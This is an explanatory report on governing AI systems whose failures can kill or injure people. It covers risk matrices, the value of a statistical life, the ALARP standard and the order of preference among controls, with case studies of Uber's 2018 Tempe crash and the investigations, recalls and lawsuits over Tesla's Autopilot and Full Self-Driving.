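# Governing AI systems whose failures can kill or injure people

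## How risk to life differs from reputational and legal risk

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can kill or injure people when they fail. They include software that drives cars on public roads, devices that track a surgeon's instruments inside a patient's head, hospital alarms for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and chatbots that people consult about symptoms or suicidal thoughts. Governing such a system means deciding who may release it and on what evidence, who monitors it afterwards, and who can switch it off. Laws settle some of these questions. The rest are left to the provider, which builds or sells the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a taxi company, which uses it.

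AI systems whose failures can kill or injure people account for a small part of what goes wrong with AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents recorded in public databases since 2016. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked video, made up 43 per cent of them. System safety failures made up 13 per cent, and not all of those involved physical injury. An organisation that manages AI risk in general will therefore spend most of its time on problems such as bad publicity, lawsuits and leaked data, and the habits it forms there can mislead it when a life is at stake.

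### Hazard, severity and residual risk

*Harm* is the injury itself. *Harm to life* means death or serious physical injury, and includes self-harm to which a system's output contributed. A *hazard* is a state that can lead to harm. When a toddler is awake upstairs and the top of the stairs is unguarded, that state is the hazard, and an injury from a fall would be the harm. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes his definition from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in automated systems. She defines a hazard as a state that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. Parents cannot control every step a toddler takes, but they can guard the stairs. Similarly, designers who start from hazards look for the states they can rule out.

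*Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *likelihood* is how often to expect it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), defines risk as a composite of the two. A risk matrix combines them on a grid. The ratings in this one are invented:

| How often a fall happens | Bruise | Broken bone | Death or permanent injury |
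|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a year | Medium | High | Extreme |
| Once in a few years | Low | Medium | High |
| Hardly ever | Low | Low | Medium |

If the parents expect a fall once in a few years and think it could kill, the open stairs rate "High". They fit a gate, and the rating drops to "Medium" because a fall will now hardly ever happen, though someone will one day forget to close the gate. The gate moves the risk down the grid by making a fall less likely, but a fall would be as bad as before. Only something like a shorter flight of stairs would move the risk sideways, by making a fall less severe. The risk that remains with the gate in place is the *residual risk*, and somebody has to decide to accept it.

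The grid is crude because frequent bruises and a very rare death both fall under "Medium". The label alone doesn't show the difference, which is one reason to keep the severity rating separate. The likelihood rating also depends on the unit of measurement. A failure that kills once in ten million uses belongs in the bottom row if the unit is one use, but if people use the system half a billion times a year, it kills somebody about once a week.

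### Who loses what

A company that loses a lawsuit can pay the damages and continue operating, and one with a bad reputation can win customers back over some years by apologising and changing the product. A death cannot be undone, which matters a good deal for software because software companies usually release early and patch faults as they find them, by which time a fault may already have killed someone.

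The *risk bearer*, the person who suffers if the system fails, is also seldom the person who decided to run it. Risk bearers differ in how much say they have. A patient who signs a consent form has some, and so does a driver who buys a car with driver assistance, provided that someone has told them the truth about the risk. A pedestrian who crosses in front of that car has not agreed to the risk at all.

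Ordinary risk management can blur the difference between risk to life and reputational or legal risk. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That definition fits a fine or a hostile headline, which the organisation bears itself, but not a death, because the organisation is then accepting a risk that someone else will bear. NIST does add, in its passage on residual risk, that the remaining risk falls directly on users and on the people and communities affected.

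If an insurer reimburses a company for a $5 million settlement over a death, the company is roughly where it was before. The same $5 million may replace the victim's salary for the family, who should have it, but it can't compensate the victim.

### A worked comparison

Apart from one government figure, the numbers that follow are invented. People use an AI system 500 million times a year, and the system causes a death in one of every 10 million uses, or 50 deaths a year. One death in ten leads to a payout of $5 million; the other families never learn of the system's role, cannot prove it, or do not sue. The company therefore expects five payouts a year, totaling $25 million. Its engineers propose a fix that would prevent all 50 deaths and cost $100 million a year. A manager who considers only the company's money will reject the fix because it costs four times what it saves.

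To weigh deaths against costs, economists use the *value of a statistical life*. This is the amount that a large group of people would together pay for a reduction in risk that prevents one death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The figure describes how people trade small risks against money, not what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already consider safety when they choose jobs and products, and that governments pursue the same benefit when they regulate. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current value as $14.2 million, for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

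| | The company's own money | The deaths themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Events in a year | 5 payouts | 50 deaths |
| Value of each | $5 million | $14.2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $25 million | $710 million |
| Result of a $100 million fix | $75 million worse off | $610 million better off |

The fix would be worth more than it costs even if it prevented only eight of the 50 deaths.

The same sums can be worked out per user. Suppose 10 million people each use the system fifty times a year, and each has a one-in-200,000 chance of dying from it in that year. At the department's figure, eliminating that risk is worth $71 a year to each user. The fix costs $10 per user, but the company's expected payouts are only $2.50 per user. A company that considers only those payouts will therefore reject a fix that every user would gladly buy.

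The result depends on how the example is set up. If the $100 million were a one-time expense instead of a yearly one, lower payouts would recover it in four years. A company willing to wait that long would make the fix, but one that plans a year at a time would not. The example also leaves out any lives the system saves. A system that causes 50 deaths and prevents 200 is worth running even without the fix, so the argument for the fix does not justify switching the system off. Estimating the deaths prevented requires knowing how well people do the same task without the system. NIST warns that this baseline is hard to establish because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

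### Whether lawsuits, insurance and reputation close the gap

The $25 million figure depends on the assumption that nine in ten families get nothing. Courts, insurers and customers can all make a company pay for the harm it does, and where they work well, a company that protects its finances also protects lives. For the two sums to match, however, the company must expect to lose an average of $14.2 million per death from all sources. That would take payouts of $14.2 million each if every family won a claim, or $142 million each if only one in ten did. The fix in this example would break even at a much lower average of $2 million per death, which the company would reach if four in ten deaths led to the $5 million payout.

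Those conditions come closest to holding when a death is visible and easy to trace. After an airliner crashes, the news spreads widely, investigators establish a cause, the families find lawyers and passengers can book with another airline. Insurance helps if the insurer understands the hazard and charges more for a dangerous system than for a safe one. If it charges everyone the same, it makes matters worse, because the company then pays the same whether or not its system kills people. Publicity can help too. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

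A hospital alarm that fails to sound is nearly the opposite case, because the patient was already ill, the family may not know that an algorithm was running, and nobody can say for certain whether an earlier warning would have saved the patient. Customers also exert little pressure here, because no user can detect a one-in-200,000 risk from experience, and some of the people at risk, such as pedestrians, are not customers. The law sometimes removes liability outright. Allmendinger and colleagues note that internet platforms in the United States are largely not liable for what third parties post. Company size also matters, because a start-up with $50 million in assets cannot lose $710 million, so its owners bear none of the loss beyond the first $50 million. A very large company, by contrast, can pay for 50 deaths with little effect on its accounts.

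Concern for reputation is an unreliable guide to safety even when it is strong. Reputational damage depends on public attention, so one death on video may damage a company more than forty that nobody filmed. Fear of that damage can also push a company to withdraw a system that saves more people than it harms. Legal caution can make systems less safe too. Plaintiffs can often obtain a company's internal documents, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer that engineers not write hazards down, and unrecorded hazards are hard to remove.

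### What companies say they worry about

Surveys and financial filings give some idea of which losses companies have in view. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of about 500 organisations, which the consultancy carried out in December 2025 and January 2026 among people with responsibility for AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) prints the answers on which AI risks the respondents considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce:

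| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Physical safety ranked fourteenth of fifteen risks, above only political stability. Respondents named reputation about five times as often, and compliance nine times. The sample spans many industries, and a bank that uses AI to sort invoices is right to say that its system will not injure anyone. Some of the 74 per cent who named inaccuracy may also have been thinking of dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose. The low ranking is therefore not proof of callousness. The change over time is a little more worrying. The share that worked to reduce physical risk fell from 9 per cent in the previous survey to 5 per cent, while the share that thought it relevant rose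 from 6 to 7. But in a sample of 500, a four-point fall is about twenty organisations and could be chance.

According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), the share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, that disclosed AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent by August 2025. A later count, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026), puts the 2025 figure at 83 per cent. In the August count, reputational risk was the most common concern, cited by 38 per cent of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20 per cent. The Conference Board's announcement also lists legal and regulatory risk, intellectual property, privacy and the adoption of new technology, but has no category for physical injury. The closest it comes is a remark by Brian Campbell,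 who leads the organisation's governance centre, that "an unsafe output", like a biased decision or a failed rollout, can lead to customer backlash and regulatory scrutiny.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' risk disclosures with what then happened. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers took 1,901 AI incidents for which the company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, and checked whether those reports mentioned the relevant type of risk. In half of the cases, none of the reports did. The incidents included 383 system safety failures for which the company had disclosed the type of risk. In 245 of those, almost two-thirds, the company described only itself as the victim, through liability, fines, lost revenue or damage to its name.

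Tesla is the exception. Its annual report of February 2021 warned that its cars had been, and would again be, in accidents that caused death or injury, and it had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 per cent of its incidents. Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that for companies of that size a single injury is too small to matter to an investor. If so, their silence is consistent with the disclosure rule, but a rule designed for investors is a poor way to find out about injuries. A filing shows only what a company tells its shareholders, and its engineers may take hazards very seriously without the filing showing it. Still, the pattern fits the worked example: a death enters the company's accounts when somebody can make the company pay for it, and otherwise tends to stay out.

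### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to consider more than their own finances. They must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, a standard engineers usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner, rather than the miner's family, has to prove the disproportion.

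ALARP is stricter than a plain comparison of costs and benefits, which would let the company in the example refuse any fix that costs more than $710 million a year. Under ALARP, the fix has to cost a good deal more than that before the company can lawfully refuse it. The law sets no multiple, but if "grossly" meant three times, the limit would be about $2.1 billion. A $100 million fix is far below either figure. Clearly, the family with the staircase would have to install a gate but would not have to move to a bungalow. British regulators also recognise an upper level of risk that they do not accept however much money it saves, and a lower level at which they ask for little beyond ordinary good practice.

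A weakness of ALARP is that an organisation can only weigh the hazards it has noticed. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how aircraft engineers look for hazards. They define the system's environment and what the system must do, then search for combinations of the two that could cause harm. They write safety requirements against each hazard and check that the requirements cover all the hazards before they check that the software meets the requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure at that last step. The failures come earlier, when nobody has seen the hazard or taken it seriously enough. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

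### The order of preference among controls

Once engineers know the hazard, they choose among controls in a fixed order. The best control removes the hazard. For a small child who could fall down the stairs, that means living on one floor. The next best is a physical or technical barrier, such as a stair gate. After that comes a warning, such as an alarm that sounds when the child nears the stairs. The last resort is to rely on people, which here means asking the parents to watch the child at every moment. Each step down the list depends more on someone who may be tired or busy when the child is in danger.

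For an AI system, removing the hazard often means giving up part of the product. A provider can confine a driverless car to streets and weather that it handles well, or leave out a dangerous function. A provider can also add a barrier, such as a separate, simpler program that checks each of the AI's actions and blocks those outside safe limits. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a guard and argue that AI needs one more than most technology does. Engineers normally show that a program is safe by using their knowledge of how it works in every circumstance. They seldom have that knowledge of a system that has learned its behaviour from data, so something else in the design has to make up for it. In the company and government frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in late 2024, they found only weaker measures: testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, and further training of the same model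 to correct it. They object that the second measure relies on the model to guard against its own failures.

Barriers can also add hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which can itself fail. Engineers also stack several controls so that one failure alone does not kill, an approach called *defence in depth*. Two barriers that each stop nine failures in ten will together let through one in a hundred, but only if they fail independently. If bad light blinds both the camera and the driver, the second barrier adds much less protection.

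Warnings and reliance on human attention take little effort to add, and providers turn to them early. A provider states an *intended use*, the purpose and conditions for which it says the system is made, and asks people to keep to it. Some will not, and where the provider could have predicted this, their conduct is *foreseeable misuse* and belongs in the hazard analysis. Dobbe cites Leveson's view that an operator's error is a product of the operator's environment, so the remedy is to change that environment. He also cites research on how frontline staff take the blame for failures of systems over which they had little control. The general public is a harder case still, because anyone can open a chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many critical systems have trained operators and were never meant to be used by untrained people.

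### Who gets to say no

The controls described so far apply to the machine and its users. Others apply to the organisation, and they determine what happens to the engineers and their $100 million proposal. *Safety culture* is the shared habits and priorities that govern how an organisation treats hazards in daily work. One sign of it is whether staff report a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Stop authority* is the recognised power of a named person or group to block a release or halt a running system. Without it, the engineers can only ask for a stop. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The person or group with stop authority can examine it, and outsiders can challenge it.

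In its voluntary 2023 framework, NIST asks organisations to deal with risks of death or serious injury first and to manage them more thoroughly than any others. It recommends that safety work begin with planning and design, and continue with rigorous simulation, testing in the setting where the system will be used, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. It also advises AI developers to learn from transport and health care, which have managed safety risks for longer. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

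The company in the example, with 50 deaths a year, would seem to fall under that last provision. But NIST does not specify how much risk is too much. It refers organisations to their sector's rules and, where there are none, asks them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. A company could set its tolerance at one death in 10 million uses, record the decision, and claim that it had followed the framework. NIST does say that the remaining risk falls on other people and that the company should document it for users. Forbidding the choice requires a regulator with power over the product, or a statute such as the European Union's AI Act, which imposes legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk.

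## Uber's test car and Tesla's driver assistance: a person as the last safeguard

Relying on people is the least preferred kind of control, but companies have relied on it for most of the automated driving on public roads. The software drives, and a person in the driver's seat watches it and takes over if it goes wrong. In Uber's test cars that person was an employee with at least three weeks of training, while in a Tesla it is the customer.

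### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, some way from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, was using the car to test its software, which had been driving for about 19 minutes with an operator behind the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings:

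| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Continued |
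| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | No change | Operator took the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg would go. Radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, tracked her from then on. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of its class; a vehicle in a lane, for instance, will probably continue along the lane. But each time the software changed an object's class, it discarded the previous positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object that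 was standing still or, if the class held for a moment, moving along the lane like other traffic. She had been walking steadily towards the car's path for the whole five seconds. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It defined an emergency as one that required more than about 70 per cent of the car's maximum braking, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gently and sounded an alert. The car therefore barely braked in crashes it could no longer avoid, even though a lower speed might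 have saved the pedestrian's life. The NTSB accepted that a short delay can be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Uber's main protection in an emergency was therefore the operator, but the design gave her no signal when the delay began. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and a cabin camera recorded her looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On her first pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. On the pass that ended in the crash, she looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would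 probably have been enough to avoid her or at least slow the car.

### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system was the kind of guard that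 Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and Uber did not give its own software the same ability to brake.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and it reduced the crew to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to tap the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her who might have objected to her using a phone.

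Uber could have used its own cameras to catch operators using phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Through these checks, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

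The company also knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the road. Its instructors used dummies to prepare operators for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no way to anticipate the hazard, and it was nobody's specific job to notice the mismatch between the software and the training. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. No manager worked only on the risks of testing on public roads, which the head of operations handled alongside other duties. The unit's crash record would not have alarmed anyone either, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had run into or sideswiped the test car.

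The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona, which had let Uber test without requiring an application or reviewing the company's safety plans.

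Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put the second operator back and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. The Volvo's own emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its radars. Engineers removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and made it account for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

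Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development team and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing, a limited form of stop authority. It expected its full safety management system to take four or five years, but sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, before that time was up.

Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, over the death. They accused her of negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). An Arizona prosecutor had announced in 2019 that she found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Dobbe's point about frontline staff taking the blame for a system's failures applies only partly here, because Vasquez could have put her phone away.

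### Why people supervise automation badly

The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which is poor monitoring by someone who has come to expect a system to work. Researchers have found it among air traffic controllers and pilots, and it contributed to the grounding of a passenger ship. It tends to get worse as the system fails less often, because the person goes longer without seeing anything that needs correcting.

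In a 1993 experiment, the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were catching far fewer of its failures. Participants did well when monitoring was their only task, which is mildly encouraging for supervised driving, where the person officially has nothing else to do. But a half-hour laboratory session is much shorter than a shift in a test car, and a bored driver can easily find a second task.

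Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 errors in 100. One error in a million miles then goes uncaught. If engineers cut the software's errors to one in 100,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80 in 100, one error in 500,000 miles goes uncaught, twice as many as before. Had the driver still caught 95 in 100, the rate would have fallen by half. Whether better software makes a supervised car safer therefore depends on how quickly the driver's attention declines as the software improves, which a developer can't learn by measuring only the software.

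Even a driver who reacts needs time to take over. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people travel at 70 mph under automatic control and asked them at intervals to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer if they had been busy with another task. The study involved no emergency, and people facing a crash will be quicker. Vasquez grabbed the wheel about a second after she looked up. But a car at 44 mph travels 65 feet in a second, and a driver spends part of that second working out what is happening.

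### When the supervisor is the customer

Uber trained its operators, banned them from using phones and could dismiss anyone who ignored the ban, whereas the people supervising Tesla's systems are customers who bought a car. Tesla has sold them two kinds of driver assistance. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also handle ordinary streets. Both are Level 2 systems on the industry's scale of automation, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road continuously and remains fully responsible.

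The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, spent more than two years investigating Autopilot. It reviewed 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It published the counts in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024):

| Type of crash | Crashes | Of which fatal |
|---|---|---|
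| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 | None listed |
| A test version of FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | None listed |
| Another driver was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |

NHTSA excluded the last three groups, a total of 377 crashes, so not all 956 can be called Autopilot crashes. The frontal crashes, which are the ones relevant to supervision, killed 14 people and injured 49. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in eight. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents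 for which NHTSA had records of the driver's actions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. One Tesla hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina in March 2023, although both the bus and the child would have been visible.

These figures cover only crashes, not the occasions when a driver took over in time, so they can't show how often supervision fails. They do show that when it fails, the driver usually had enough time to act. The drivers had also passed Tesla's attention checks at the time, so the checks were failing to detect inattentive drivers.

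NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an outlier, because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where and how the system would operate. A driver who tried to adjust the steering by hand felt resistance, and then the automatic steering switched off, which discourages people from taking part in the driving. In the other cars NHTSA tested, the assistance paused and then resumed by itself. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, and noted that competitors used words such as "assist".

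Together, these findings make inattention a foreseeable misuse. Tesla intended the system for drivers who watch the road at all times. Decades of research had shown that many people would not, and Tesla's cars were sending the company data on crashes in which drivers had not been watching.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, an estimated 2,031,220 according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a role.

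The remedy was a software update, so nobody had to bring a car in. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists its five parts. Warnings about inattention became larger on two models and moved closer to the driver's line of sight. Monitoring became stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and when approaching traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. With a new optional setting, a driver who accidentally cancelled the automatic steering would also cancel the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably.

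Most of these changes are warnings or penalties, which sit near the bottom of the order of preference. Tesla could, at least in principle, have used a stronger control by confining Autopilot to the highways it was designed for, much as Uber's software would start only on roads the company had already mapped. Tesla instead chose to monitor drivers more closely on other roads, which kept a feature that customers liked but left the hazard in place.

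In April 2024 NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, and closed its investigation. On the same day it opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, nine of them frontal. Some crashes would have happened even if the update had halved the crash rate, so 20 among two million cars don't prove that it failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage, which it would need to determine whether the update had worked.

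The agency also had objections that did not depend on crash counts. Engineers at its test centre covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. That test does not show how well the update works with the camera uncovered, but drivers can also cover the camera. The setting meant to address accidental cancellation was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring after the recall.

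By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls of physical parts come close to that rate, which is an advantage of fixing cars through software. But the rate measures only how many cars received the update, not whether drivers respond to its warnings.

Other manufacturers also had weak monitoring. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated systems. It rated 11 "poor", including Autopilot and FSD, and none "good".

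Attention has since shifted to FSD. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million cars over concerns that FSD may fail to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers about it, according to Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The inquiry is now an engineering analysis, a stage that can precede a recall, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*. Glare, fog or snow on a lens can blind the cameras without any obvious sign in the cabin. A driver who gets no warning may not realise when to be most alert, and a camera that checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road does not supply that warning.

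### A verdict in Miami

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, neither of whom had bought a Tesla or agreed to supervise one.

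In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American site Electrek. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The jury evidently agreed that most of the fault was his, but it still held Tesla partly liable, so the instruction to stay attentive was not a complete defence.

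Tesla appealed the verdict. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. They also argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. Applying the limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. A bill in the Florida Senate to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems failed in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

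The full award of $243 million is about 17 times the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. One such verdict could therefore offset many deaths for which the company paid nothing. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla could not have known in 2019 what a jury would decide.

### A crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 missed the mandatory right turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on, Fortune (2026) reported. NHTSA opened an investigation within days. It has carried out nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Emirates 24|7 puts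 the deaths in those crashes at about two dozen.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, gave a different account on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as writing that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and was still pressing the pedal after the crash. At that point the public had only the accounts of two parties, both of whom had a lot to lose.

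The NTSB's preliminary findings, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), largely support Tesla. The driver had engaged FSD, as he told police. But data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator fully, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street when it crashed. Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

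The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the pedal data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, or he may have been ill. The preliminary findings also do not cover what FSD was doing just before he pressed it. So far, the crash is poor evidence that FSD drives into houses, but it does raise the question of whether a car should be designed to respond to a fully pressed accelerator on a street that is about to end.

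### Tesla's defence

Tesla argues that it tells drivers to stay attentive, that the car warns them when they don't, and that they are responsible for what happens. The Katy findings show why the company insists on this, because a driver's first account can leave out the decisive fact. The argument is weaker for the frontal crashes that NHTSA analysed, in which drivers did what a large body of research predicts. It also doesn't address the risk to the pedestrian or the occupant of the house, who received none of the warnings.

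Tesla also says that its cars crash less often with Autopilot in use. Its safety report for the third quarter of 2024 gave one crash for every 7.08 million miles with Autopilot, against a US average of one for every 670,000 miles, which puts the Autopilot crash rate at less than a tenth of the average.

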